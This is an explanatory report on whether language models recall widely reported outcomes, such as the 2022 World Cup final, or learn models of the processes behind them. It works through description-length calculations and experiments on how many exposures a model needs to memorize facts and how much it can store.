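# When Language Models Memorize Reported Outcomes and When They Model the Events

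## Text about events that have already happened

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Given the unfinished sentence "The 2022 World Cup final was won by", any current model will correctly continue with "Argentina", which beat France on penalties after a 3–3 draw in Qatar on 18 December 2022.

A model can arrive at that word in two ways. It may have been trained on reports that state the match's outcome and have kept a link between this final and its winner. Completing the sentence from that link is lookup, or recall. Or the model may have learned something about football in general, such as how the strength and recent form of two teams affect the result, and may apply it to Argentina and France. A process model is anything a model has learned that predicts the outcomes of a whole class of events from their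 circumstances, including events that don't appear in its training data.

A process model can do little to predict the winner of the 2022 World Cup final, because even forecasters disagreed about the favorite. NEWS.am Sport (2022) reported before the match that the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Argentina a 53 percent chance and France 47. Two days before kick-off, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *World Cup final prediction, pick* (2022) called France "the slightest of favorites". So a model that names Argentina with near certainty is remembering the result, however much it may also know about football. In most other sentences, it is harder to tell whether a model is remembering, because recall and a good forecast can produce the same word.

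Whether a model has memorized reported outcomes or learned to model the events matters for a well-known argument about how capable language models can become. According to that argument, a program that predicts text well enough must have learned how the world the text describes works.

### How a model learns to predict

Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training compares those probabilities with the token that follows. The penalty for a poor prediction, log loss, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token, measured in bits. Suppose, for simplicity, that "Argentina" is a single token. A model that had learned only FiveThirtyEight's forecast would give it 53 percent, for a loss of −log₂ 0.53, or 0.92 bits. A model that had memorized the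 result and gave "Argentina" 99 percent would have a loss of about 0.01 bits. Memorizing the result reduces the loss by about 0.9 bits each time the sentence appears, though storing it uses some of the model's capacity.

Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine its probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a single training step in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, the model predicts the next word in a medical record. The patient became confused and developed tremors, and the ammonia level in the blood was found to be... The model gives 70 percent to "elevated", 20 percent to "normal" and 10 percent to other words. The next word is "normal", so training shifts every parameter very slightly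 in the direction that would have made "normal" more likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe that shift as strengthening whatever medical understanding had made "normal" more likely. It may do that, but the rule for adjusting parameters only raises the probability of the right word, and a link between this one record and the word "normal" would raise it too. Likewise, at every step of training, the model could learn the World Cup answer either by memorizing the reported result or by modeling the event.

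Developers call this procedure pretraining when they run it on a large collection of web pages, books and other writing. They then train the model further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, described this later stage as telling the network how to behave rather than teaching it new knowledge. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. A model with a cutoff in November 2022 could only have forecast the final, while one with a later cutoff might also be able to recall it.

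### The argument from prediction to understanding

Yudkowsky (2023) gave the best-known form of the argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a short essay about OpenAI's GPT models. The argument's steps are roughly as follows.

1. Pretraining penalizes a model for every token it predicts badly, and the penalty goes on falling as predictions improve. Nothing special happens at the point where a human reader would do no better.
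2. Much text records things that its author only observed. A reporter writes down who won. A model that meets the report has to put a probability on the winner before it sees the name.
3. Predicting a text can therefore be harder than writing it, and for some texts harder than anything a human can do.
4. To predict such texts better, a model has to learn about whatever produced the events in them.
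5. A model that predicts text well enough has therefore learned the processes behind the text, and it may come to know more about them than the authors did.

Yudkowsky gives some clear examples of the third step. The internet probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply primes, but a predictor reading from left to right has to factor each number. Pairs of a hash and its plaintext are even harder to predict. A hash function turns a text into a code that nobody can feasibly reverse, so anyone can write such a pair, but almost nobody could predict the plaintext from the hash. His other examples are news stories and the results sections of scientific papers, where perhaps no human would have been clever enough to predict what happened next.

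The argument depends most on its fourth step, which Yudkowsky credits to Sutskever. It holds that a program that gets better at predicting text is also getting better at predicting "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow". Sutskever had said much the same in public a few weeks before. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes him telling Jensen Huang, the chipmaker's head, that a network trained to predict the next word learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". He made a stronger claim to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to its creation. He also rejected the idea that such training could at best match human performance.

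In Alan Thompson's transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever gives Huang the example of a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces the criminal's name. To predict the name, a reader has to have followed the clues, so Sutskever takes better prediction of that word as a sign of better understanding.

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 AGI Friday newsletter, makes this argument with a hypothetical example in which doctors write up cases of a disease that none of them understands. In one case, a bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. A weak model predicts "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". According to the newsletter, a better model would develop a theory of the disease, even though the doctors never had one. The economist Tom Cunningham similarly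 suggests in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) that a model trained on people's records of events in the sky might find cycles that the observers had missed, and so predict those events better than they could.

### Reading the result before predicting it

The second step assumes that the model, like a journalist writing a preview on 16 December 2022, has no information about what happened. This assumption is false for a model already trained on a thousand accounts of the final.

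About 1.5 billion people watched that match on television. The winner is named in match reports, encyclopedia articles, biographies of the players, quizzes and previews of later tournaments. A model does not necessarily read these in the order they were written, so it may read a biography of Lionel Messi that mentions the trophy before it reads any preview of the final. An exposure is one occasion in training when the model reads a report of a given fact. On its first exposure to Argentina's win, the model is in a forecaster's position and can do little better than 53 percent. By some later exposure it has stored the answer and no longer has to forecast the result. After that, training on thousands more reports of the match does not push it to understand football.

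Texts often give an outcome first and the details afterwards, as Tom Shlomi pointed out in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. A newspaper puts the winner in the headline, so a model that reaches the third paragraph can copy the name from a few lines up without working it out from the events. Shlomi was making a good point in favor of prediction, because a model trained on chess records that state the winner before the moves could play very well if asked to continue a game that white wins. The model still has to predict the moves even when the text gives the result.

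The examples in the argument differ in whether a model could succeed by recalling the outcome. With a fresh hash there is nothing to recall, so a predictor must reverse the function to succeed. The ammonia reading probably appears in only one patient's record, so memorizing the record would help only if the model read it again, whereas general medical knowledge would also help with the next patient. Similarly, each case of the bat farmer's disease is new, but the pattern recurs. If Sutskever's detective novel came out last week, the model has only the clues to work from. If it is a classic, a model can supply the murderer's name without following the plot, because reviews and study guides have been naming the murderer for decades.

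Yudkowsky chose news stories as an example because the events in them are so hard to foresee. They are a poor example when the news is famous and a much better one when it is obscure. A fourth-division match that one local paper covered is more like the ammonia reading than like the World Cup final.

This does not refute the argument, because a model that has learned how football results come about predicts the text slightly better for every match it reads about, including the many matches it will read about only once. But the fourth step says that a model *has to* learn about the process in order to predict better, which is false for any outcome that the text repeats often enough for the model to memorize it.

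### Replies to Yudkowsky

Nobody in the original discussion raised repeated reports in quite this form. Two of the replies bear on it all the same.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, agreed in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that GPT models are predictors and could become much smarter than people, but asked where their useful thinking comes from. One could ask a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, or to predict what a human would write while reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the model does better the second way, then some of its ability comes from reasoning steps copied from people, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do in people. Christiano expected direct prediction to be better in some respects, because a model can draw on a great deal of tacit knowledge about news that humans lack, and human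 reasoning steps to be better in others and for most economically valuable work. A nearly perfect model would have little use for the human steps, but he expected AI to transform the world well before then, so experiments would have to show how much those steps help earlier models.

Comparing a model's immediate answers with its answers after step-by-step reasoning is uninformative when the model has memorized the outcome, because it can then answer correctly without reasoning. The comparison has to use events that are not covered in the model's training data, and in later tests on such events, step-by-step reasoning helped. Christiano's suggestion also complicates the choice between recall and process models. People write about how they forecast elections and matches as well as who won, so a model could learn a usable method of predicting football from pundits without deriving one from the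 scores.

He was also doubtful about drawing conclusions from the difficulty of a task. If each player in rock-paper-scissors saw an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance, perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which makes the game in one sense extremely hard. But a program that won a third of its games would have achieved nothing, because it could do that by guessing. Similarly, a perfect predictor of news would need superhuman insight, but that tells us very little about a model that is far from perfect.

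Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, made the related argument that brains and language models both have limited resources and must allocate them to reduce their errors. We can therefore infer little about what a system will learn from what the loss would ideally reward. Kulveit observed that some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and that the difficulty of the task is no evidence of their abilities. He distinguished systematic errors in human writing, which a model may predict best by reproducing whatever causes them, from random errors, which would usually be a waste of resources to try to predict.

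Football results divide in much the same way. Strong teams tend to beat weak ones, and this pattern is systematic and easy to learn. The result of a particular penalty shoot-out is close to random, so a model that must get it right would do better to memorize it than to model how the goalkeepers play. The winner's name is also just one token among many. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that the loss counts every token equally, so in a sentence about a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of Kenya, better prediction of "capital" lowers the loss as much as an equal improvement on "Kenya". Facts and processes compete for the same parameters with each other and with grammar, spelling and everything else that helps to predict a page.

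Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) likens next-token prediction to a neuroscience theory that the brain builds its model of the world by constantly predicting what it will sense next. The likeness is real, but it does little to show whether a language model is recalling a reported outcome or modeling the event. People who watched the final have a working model of the world and still answer the question about its winner from memory.

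Yudkowsky replied to Kulveit that he had been arguing against the common assumption that a program trained to imitate human text cannot become smarter than that text. He said he had not meant that predicting text is harder in principle than the tasks humans evolved to solve. Kulveit agreed that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, and in the later reviews of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* he objected to only one step of the reasoning. A reviewer there added that the question had become somewhat academic by 2024, since developers no longer train models only to predict human text.

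Yudkowsky seems to be right about the ceiling, and his main critics agree. But a model could be on course to surpass every human forecaster and still answer nearly every question about a famous match by recalling the score. The objective keeps rewarding better prediction, but it does not determine how a given model achieves it. Recall is clearly favored for the World Cup final, while a match that nobody has played yet can only be predicted with a process model. It remains to be shown which method prevails for the results in between, which a model reads about once, five times, or a few hundred times, and how that depends on the event, the model's size, and the amount of training text.

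## What it costs to store an outcome and what it costs to model the event

Storing an outcome and modeling an event both lower a model's loss and take up some of its capacity. Bits can measure both the reduction in loss and the capacity used, so the two methods can be compared directly. The standard tool for such comparisons is the minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. It treats learning as data compression, so the best account of some data is the one that lets a sender transmit the data in the fewest bits, including the bits needed to transmit the account itself.

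In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald illustrates the idea with three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly contains the whole sequence. The third has about four times as many zeros as ones. Nobody could predict its next digit with certainty, but a code that exploits the imbalance cuts the sequence to about 7,200 bits. Football results are like the third sequence because home wins are more common than away wins, but most of the uncertainty about the results remains.

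### Two-part codes

The simplest version of the principle is the two-part code. The sender first transmits a hypothesis about the data, then the data encoded with the help of that hypothesis, and the description length is the total length of the two messages. Grünwald gives the example of a table of the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. The sender can transmit Newton's formula, the heights, and the small differences between the measured times and the times calculated from the formula. A complicated enough formula would match every measurement exactly, but writing it down would usually take more bits than it saved.

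In an ideal code, the number of bits each outcome takes up in the second message equals its log loss under the hypothesis. Blier and Ollivier (2018) note in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that the sum of these lengths over a dataset is within one bit of the total loss that training is meant to reduce. For example, someone who already has FiveThirtyEight's forecast needs 0.92 bits to learn that Argentina won the 2022 World Cup final.

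It is harder to say how long the first message should be. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. Similarly, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, a 2025 paper that applies two-part codes to the type of neural network behind current language models, leaves the designer free to choose a prior over the network's parameters, and this choice determines which networks count as simple. Any figure for the code length of a process model is therefore partly an assumption. It is safer to rely on how the total code lengths change as the text covers more events or repeats the same ones.

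### Four ways to encode the same results

The derivation below is this report's own. It applies the two-part code to a text that reports N distinct events, with rᵢ reports of event i. R is the total number of reports, or the sum of all the rᵢ. Four other quantities matter:

- H is the uncertainty of an outcome, in bits, for someone who knows only the base rates, such as how often home teams win.
- I is the average number of bits of that uncertainty that a process model removes.
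- K is the number of bits needed to describe the process model.
- a is the overhead of a table entry, meaning the bits needed to link a stored outcome to the right event.

Blier and Ollivier assume that the receiver already has the inputs and lacks only the labels. We likewise assume that the receiver knows which event each report is about and the circumstances a process model would use, such as which teams played, but not the outcomes. The sender can supply the outcomes in four ways.

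1. **Base rates alone cost H × R.** Each report costs H bits, however many times the text has already given the result.
2. **A table costs N × (H + a).** The sender pays for each outcome once, and all the reports of it are then free.
3. **A process model costs K + (H − I) × R.** Every report is cheaper by I bits, but none is free.
4. **A process model with a table costs K + N × (H − I + a).** The table now has to supply only the residual, the part of each outcome that the process model leaves unpredicted.

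Adding event i to a table changes the number of bits needed for that event from rᵢ × H to H + a. The entry therefore saves bits when rᵢ exceeds 1 + a/H. It never does so for an event with only one report, because the entry would use H + a bits to save H.

Whether a process model saves bits overall depends on whether there is also a table of outcomes. Without a table, the process model saves I bits on every report, so it gives a net saving when I × R exceeds K. With a table, repeated reports already take no extra bits, and the process model can only shorten each entry, so it gives a net saving when I × N exceeds K. In that case, a thousand reports of different matches favor a process model because they add a thousand to N, while a thousand extra reports of the World Cup final add nothing.

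In practice, a sender would store only the events that are reported often in the text. The process model then saves I bits once for each event in the table, and I bits on every report of an event outside it. It also makes some entries unnecessary, because it raises the number of reports needed to justify an entry to 1 + a/(H − I). If a rule predicts outcomes perfectly, as in arithmetic, I equals H and the sender doesn't need to store any outcomes.

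### A football example

Suppose that home teams win 45 percent of matches, draw 25 percent and lose 30 percent. These base rates leave H = 1.54 bits of uncertainty per match. A process model reduces that uncertainty by I = 0.14 bits and takes K = 5,000 bits to describe, enough for 500 numbers of 10 bits each. The overhead a is 5 bits per match, roughly the number needed to identify 10,000 matches in an agreed list of 120,000 fixtures. Each result appears in the text 20 times.

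| Method | Formula | Bits for 10,000 matches | Bits for 100,000 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates alone | H × R | 308,000 | 3,080,000 |
| Table | N × (H + a) | 65,400 | 654,000 |
| Process model | K + (H − I) × R | 285,000 | 2,805,000 |
| Process model with table | K + N × (H − I + a) | 69,000 | 645,000 |

With 10,000 matches, the method that takes the fewest bits is to memorize all the results and learn nothing about football. The process model would shorten the table by 1,400 bits but takes 5,000 bits itself, so it starts to reduce the total only at about 35,700 matches. For a sender without a table, it would do so after 35,700 *reports*, which about 1,800 matches supply. An individual table entry saves more bits than it takes up much sooner, from the fifth report of its match onward.

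The assumed value of I is close to what forecasters achieve. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (Pitcan, 2026) compared forecasts for 2,660 matches in Serie A, Italy's top division, between 2019 and 2026. Converted to bits, the loss per match was 1.565 for base rates, 1.422 for a model that rates each club's attack and defense, and 1.388 for bookmakers' closing odds. Compared with base rates, the ratings model cut the loss by 0.14 bits per match and the bookmakers' odds cut it by 0.18. If the bookmakers' odds were used as the process model and also took 5,000 bits to describe, the break-even point would be about 28,000 matches instead of 35,700.

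A larger sample gives a lower value for I. Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, converted five bookmakers' odds into probabilities for 90,014 matches, with a loss of about 1.45 bits per match. If base rates in those leagues also left 1.54 bits of uncertainty per match, the odds removed only 0.09 bits, and the break-even point rises to about 54,000 matches. For 10,000 matches, the table alone is smaller at either value of I. It would take 65,400 bits, while the process model with a table would take 68,600 at I = 0.18 and 69,500 at I = 0.09.

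A better model of football probably wouldn't help much. Blier and Ollivier point out that no code can save more than the information the inputs contain about the labels. For football, bookmakers' odds may already be close to that limit. When Pitcan combined the ratings model's forecasts with the odds, the best weight for the ratings model was zero. A version based on shots on target contained some information that the goals-based version lacked, but it added nothing to the odds either. Even the bookmakers' odds removed only about 11 percent of the uncertainty in Serie A, so almost all of a football result is residual.

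### Where the bits of a process model go

The number of bits K depends on how much of the process model has to be written down. Serie A has 20 clubs, and Pitcan's model gives each club one rating for attack and one for defense. At 10 bits per rating, the ratings for one season take 400 bits. Over the season's 380 matches, they save only 53 bits if a table already holds the results. Without a table, and with 20 reports of each match, they save over 1,000. So the ratings save more bits than they take up only if the predictor hasn't stored the scores.

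A rule for working out ratings from earlier results takes far fewer bits to send, because the sender describes it once for all clubs and seasons. *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (Shelopugin and Sirotkin, 2026) presents a system of this kind, which updates each club's rating after every match. Its dataset contains 1,214,192 club matches played since 2000 by 8,402 clubs, nearly all from the top two divisions of 166 countries. If a rule saved 0.14 bits per match, it would save about 170,000 bits, even for someone who had memorized every result. That is 34 times the 5,000 bits assumed for describing the rule.

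A language model may have stored only some past scores, and may be unable to combine them while predicting a word. Information about a club's strength, on the other hand, also helps to predict sentences about its transfer fees, its league position and its fans' expectations. It can therefore be worth the capacity it uses even if predicting results alone wouldn't justify it.

Most of those 1.2 million matches probably receive little coverage in any training text, which favors the process model. Suppose a text reports 10,000 famous matches 20 times each and 100,000 obscure ones once each. The best plan without a process model is to store the famous results and use base rates for the obscure ones, which takes 219,400 bits. With the process model, the total falls to 209,000 bits. Ten elevenths of what the process model saves comes from the obscure matches, even though they make up only a third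 of the reports.

### State elections

Elections are much more predictable than football matches. In the 2020 US presidential election, Joe Biden won 26 of the 51 contests in the states and the District of Columbia, so the base rates left almost exactly 1 bit of uncertainty in each. *Scoring 2020 U.S. Presidential Election Predictions* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, added up the loss over all 51 contests for three sets of forecasts made the day before the vote. The total was 7.51 bits for The Economist's model, 9.24 for FiveThirtyEight's, and 12.14 for prices on the betting market PredictIt. The forecasts removed between 0.76 and 0.85 bits per contest, around five times what bookmakers remove from a football match. The post treats the states as independent, which they aren't, but a commenter who accounted for correlations between states got similar totals of 7.84 for The Economist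 and 9.03 for FiveThirtyEight.

Much of this predictability comes from earlier votes. 270toWin's *‘Same Since’ Electoral Maps* shows that 44 of the 50 states voted for the same party in the two most recent presidential elections. A forecaster who expects each state to repeat its last result, with a 12 percent chance of a change, removes almost half of the uncertainty without any polls, leaving about 0.53 bits per state.

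But state elections give a process model few distinct events to predict. At FiveThirtyEight's level of accuracy, a model that took 5,000 bits to describe would need to cover about 6,100 state contests before it saved space over a table of outcomes. That is about 120 presidential elections, and the United States has held 60. A rule that each state repeats its last vote might take 50 bits to describe and would save space by the third election. An elaborate election model would have to make up the difference by helping to predict other contests, such as those for governor or Congress, or other writing about politics.

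The remaining uncertainty is also very uneven. The 12 states that the LessWrong post identified as competitive in 2020 account for 7.36 of The Economist's 7.51 bits, and the other 39 contests account for 0.15. Because a stored entry has to supply only what the process model got wrong, an efficient predictor would store the upsets and infer the other results. With FiveThirtyEight's probabilities, which zackmdavis lists in *logarithmic scores for state-by-state predictions of U.S. presidential election 2020*, and the same overhead of 5 bits, Biden's win in California is worth storing only after about 2,300 reports. Donald Trump's win in Florida, to which FiveThirtyEight had given a 32 percent chance, is worth storing after five.

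Close states were still hard to predict in 2024. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares forecasts for the seven battleground states by Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and result. A forecaster who always gives 50 percent scores 0.25. The betting market Polymarket did best with 0.167, about the score of someone who gives every eventual winner 59 percent, and FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.230.

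A language model will often have less information than these forecasters, who had the latest polls. A sentence such as "Trump won Florida in 2020" mentions no polls, so the model can use them only if they appear earlier in the same passage or if it has stored them. The totals above don't include the bits needed to store them.

### Reading each report once

Prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential", matches language model training better than a two-part code does. A model in training has to predict each passage before it can learn from it, whereas the sender of a two-part code knows all the data before deciding what to write down. In prequential coding, the sender and receiver start with identical copies of an untrained model. As *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains, the sender encodes the first item using the model's prediction, both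 sides train their copies on it, the sender encodes the next item using the updated model, and so on to the end. The sender doesn't transmit the parameters, because the receiver can reproduce them by running the same training.

The length of the whole message is the sum of the losses on each item just before the model trained on it. If a model reads its training text once, this is its training loss added up over the run. Blier and Ollivier measured such code lengths for image classifiers. One network, trained on a collection of small photographs, CIFAR-10, was predicting labels better than chance after 1,000 images. But its early predictions had been worse than chance, so its total loss took about 5,000 images to fall below the total for random guessing. In a prequential code, K appears as the extra loss on everything the model reads before it has learned how the events work, rather than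 as a separate message.

Even a model that stored every result perfectly after one reading would have to predict the first report of each result. In the football example, it would need 15,400 bits to encode the first reports of the 10,000 matches and none for the other 190,000 reports. Only a process model can reduce the number of bits needed for first reports, and it saves I bits on each. The condition for this ideal memorizer is therefore still that I × N must exceed K.

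Real models often need several exposures to a fact before they can recall it, which makes a process model more valuable. Suppose a model has to predict the first five reports of every match without help from memory. Over the 50,000 such reports from the 10,000 matches, the process model saves 7,000 bits, more than the 5,000 bits it requires. The break-even point drops from 35,700 matches to about 7,100.

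Training on the same text again has the opposite effect. A second pass doubles the exposures to every match but adds no new matches, so the model gets more chances to store results and none to predict a result it hasn't seen. The training loss from a second pass also doesn't count toward a code length, since the receiver would already have the data.

Researchers also use prequential coding to estimate how much a model has learned. They take the total loss during training and subtract the finished model's loss on the same data. Blier and Ollivier interpret the difference as the amount of information that the parameters contain about the data. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call it the regret and point out that this interpretation isn't obvious, because a prequential code encodes only labels, not parameters. They prove that, for a model that fits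 its training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is at least as large as the description length of its parameters, in a sense they define precisely.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar quantity, the area under the loss curve above its final level, as a rough measure of how much structure a model has extracted from its data. The paper contrasts this structure with random content such as passwords, which a model can't learn to predict.

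Repeated reports make the loss curve harder to interpret that way. If a model stores each match result after one exposure, all 15,400 bits of loss on the first reports count toward the area, even if the model has learned nothing about football except the scores. A large area shows that the parameters store a lot of information, which may be a model of the process that produces the results, a table of the results, or some of each.

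### Where the analogy with compression breaks down

Gradient descent, the usual training method, does not explicitly minimize description length. Its loss corresponds only to the second message of a two-part code. A model's billions of parameters are there whether or not it uses them, and the ordinary training loss does not rise when they are filled with match results. Developers often add a mild penalty on large parameters, which Blier and Ollivier liken to a prior over networks, but this penalty doesn't count bits either.

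Networks can store information that an efficient code would not. Image classifiers trained on randomly assigned labels have learned them perfectly. Random labels have no pattern, so memorizing them can't shorten the total description. Blier and Ollivier prove this by showing that there are far fewer short programs than possible lists of labels. They also trained a network on random labels using a variational method, which counts the information in the parameters as part of the description. That network memorized nothing and gave every label the same probability.

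More surprisingly, the variational method, which is designed to compress data, compressed real labels much less than ordinary training did. Sending the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits takes 199,000 bits without a model. The variational method reduced this to 22,200 bits, and ordinary training, measured with a prequential code, reduced it to 4,100. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 166,000, 89,000 and 45,300. Blier and Ollivier leave the reason as an open problem. A network trained in the usual way may therefore behave like a good compressor in many cases, but this isn't guaranteed in any particular case.

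The break-even points for memorized results and process models are a better guide to what is worth learning from the text than to what a network will learn. A network with spare capacity may store a result it has read only twice, because it doesn't need that capacity for anything else. It may also learn a process model from 10,000 matches, even though the totals show that the model isn't worth having at that number. Every first report gives a small push toward better forecasting, and gradient descent follows these pushes without any comparison between their sum and K.

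## How many repetitions it takes to store an outcome

The football example assumed that a model might need five reports of a result before memory helped. In experiments, models have usually needed far more exposures, often hundreds, to recall a new fact reliably. The number depends on the model's size, the wording of the reports, and how much other text the model reads between them.

### What a single exposure does

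In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used OLMo, a language model whose developers have published its training text and saved versions from many stages of training. They resumed training from these saved versions and added 120 invented passages to the text. One passage describes the fortieth government of Mars and the political reforms of its prime minister, Zorgon. None of this could have appeared in OLMo's earlier training text.

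Forty of the passages appeared once. Another forty appeared ten times word for word, at intervals of 100 training steps, and the last forty appeared ten times in different wordings. Each step covered about 4 million tokens, so the model processed about 420 million tokens between exposures. Chang and colleagues tracked the log probability the model gave the correct endings of 1,800 test sentences. Some came straight from the passages, some were paraphrases, and the rest required the model to combine facts from different parts of a passage.

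The probability of the correct ending jumped after each exposure and then began to fall. The gains built up because the next exposure came before the previous gain had fully disappeared. The first exposure had the largest effect. A version of OLMo with 7 billion parameters gained more per exposure than one with 1 billion, but a version already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one trained on 170 billion.

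To describe forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the total gain remained at each step after the last exposure. This share, R, fell in proportion to the logarithm of the time elapsed:

ΔR ≈ −a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

For sentences taken directly from the passages, the 7-billion-parameter model's decay constant a was between 0.18 and 0.26. It therefore lost roughly a fifth to a quarter of its gain by the tenth step, the same amount again by the hundredth, and so on. Extending these lines to zero suggests that the gain would vanish after 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the stage of training, the wording and the type of test sentence. If a fact's appearances are further apart than that, the model forgets each one before the next and never learns the fact, however long it trains. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows learning the learnability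 threshold.

Dividing the length of a training run by this gap gives a rough minimum for how many times a fact must appear. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens. If that model forgot at the same rate as OLMo, a fact would need at least 13 evenly spaced reports on the most favorable estimate and about 200 on the least favorable. Even then, the model would only be accumulating some memory of the fact and might not yet be able to state it.

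These figures are rough because the experiment tracked forgetting for about 1,500 steps, or 6 billion tokens, and even the shortest estimated gap is more than ten times that long. The estimates also depend heavily on training settings. When Chang and colleagues processed one-sixteenth as much text per step, the estimated gap shrank to between 2 and 9 billion tokens.

### From first exposure to reliable recall

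Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how accuracy grows with the number of exposures to a fact. They generated 2,048 invented facts, for example, that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. They had a language model write 200 to 300 short texts about each fact in each language, including blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. They mixed these into the training text of models with 360 million parameters, varying the number of exposures, and tested the models with four-choice questions.

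Without any exposures, the English model answered 34 percent of the questions correctly, somewhat better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and leveled off at around 96 percent near 1,000 exposures.

Four-choice questions are easier than completing a sentence, because the model only has to prefer the right answer to three wrong ones. Models can also get them right by guessing. When Gaber and colleagues tested invented facts about people with common names, models that had never read those facts got 60 percent right, possibly because some of the facts overlapped with real people or because the questions had flaws. The effect of exposure is therefore only the rise from 60 percent to about 87 percent.

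The figure of 300 can't be applied directly to a large model. The models in this experiment were trained on only 7.2 billion tokens, so 300 exposures meant one every 24 million tokens. Over 15 trillion tokens, they would be 50 billion tokens apart, leaving much more time to forget. But larger models learn more from each exposure, and it isn't clear which effect is stronger.

Exposures in another language may hardly count. In a 360-million-parameter model trained on English and Arabic, Gaber and colleagues found that training on a fact in one language helped with questions in the other only 0.9 percent as much as training on it in the language of the question, which they could not distinguish from zero. With 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9 percent. The two languages use different tokens, which seems to be enough to block the transfer, since a model trained on two copies of English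 with separate sets of tokens didn't transfer facts between the copies either. Arabic reports of the 2022 World Cup final may therefore do little to help a model complete an English sentence about it. Spanish reports may help more, since "Argentina" is spelled the same in Spanish and English.

### How much a model can hold

A model that has had enough exposures can still run out of capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this limit with imaginary people. Each person had a random name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and the employer determined the city of work. A model can't infer random attributes, so it has to store them. Storing which of 263 employers a person has takes about 8 bits, and storing all of a person's attributes except the name takes 47.6 bits.

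Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million people. They calculated how many bits each model had stored by subtracting its total loss on the names and attributes alone from the loss that random guessing would give. After 1,000 exposures to each person, the models that stored the most held between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. After 100 exposures, the maximum was about 1 bit per parameter, and models built like the older GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as those built like Llama.

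At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits. In the football example, a stored result took about 6.5 bits, including the link to its match. Storing all 1.2 million matches in Shelopugin and Sirotkin's dataset would take about 8 million bits, or less than 0.1 percent of the model's capacity. The model also uses that capacity for other text, but the first obstacle to storing most matches is probably that too few reports of them exist.

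In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each string contained 704 bits. They then took the total bits in the strings and subtracted the bits needed to encode the strings using the trained model. This difference grew as they added more strings until it reached a maximum, which they took as the model's capacity.

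The higher figure may partly reflect longer training, since models went through the smaller sets of strings many thousands of times. With 8 million strings, the largest set, a model saw each string only about 256 times and memorized a little over half its usual maximum. This roughly matches the biography results, where models stored about half as much after 100 exposures as after 1,000.

### Separating a dataset from the process behind it

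Random strings leave nothing to learn except the strings themselves. Ordinary text also has patterns, so Morris and colleagues divide what a model has learned from it into two parts. Generalization is information about the process that generates text of that kind. Unintended memorization is any further information about the particular passages in the training data. To measure it, they compare the trained model with a reference model, which stands in for the true process:

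unintended memorization = −log₂ p(reference) + log₂ max{p(reference), p(trained)}

Here p is the probability each model gives to the passage. The formula counts the bits the trained model saves over the reference, or zero if it saves none. If FiveThirtyEight's forecast were the reference for the 2022 final, a model that gave "Argentina" 99 percent would have memorized about 0.9 bits, nearly all of the residual.

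The measure works only if the reference model wasn't trained on reports of the result. For one of their tests on web text, Morris and colleagues used a reference model trained on far more text than the model under study, including all of that model's training data. If the text included reports of the final, such a reference model could have memorized the winner too, and the formula would then count a smaller model's recall of the winner as generalization. Removing duplicate passages, as Morris and colleagues did, doesn't solve this problem, because two reports of the same match usually differ in wording.

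As Morris and colleagues trained models on more web text, unintended memorization increased at first. It fell once the text contained more information than the model could store, and at about the same point the model's predictions of unseen text started to improve. They suggest that a model without room for individual passages has to rely on what the passages have in common, although other factors also affect when a model learns a rule. Models trained on the largest datasets could complete passages from their training text hardly more often than passages outside it.

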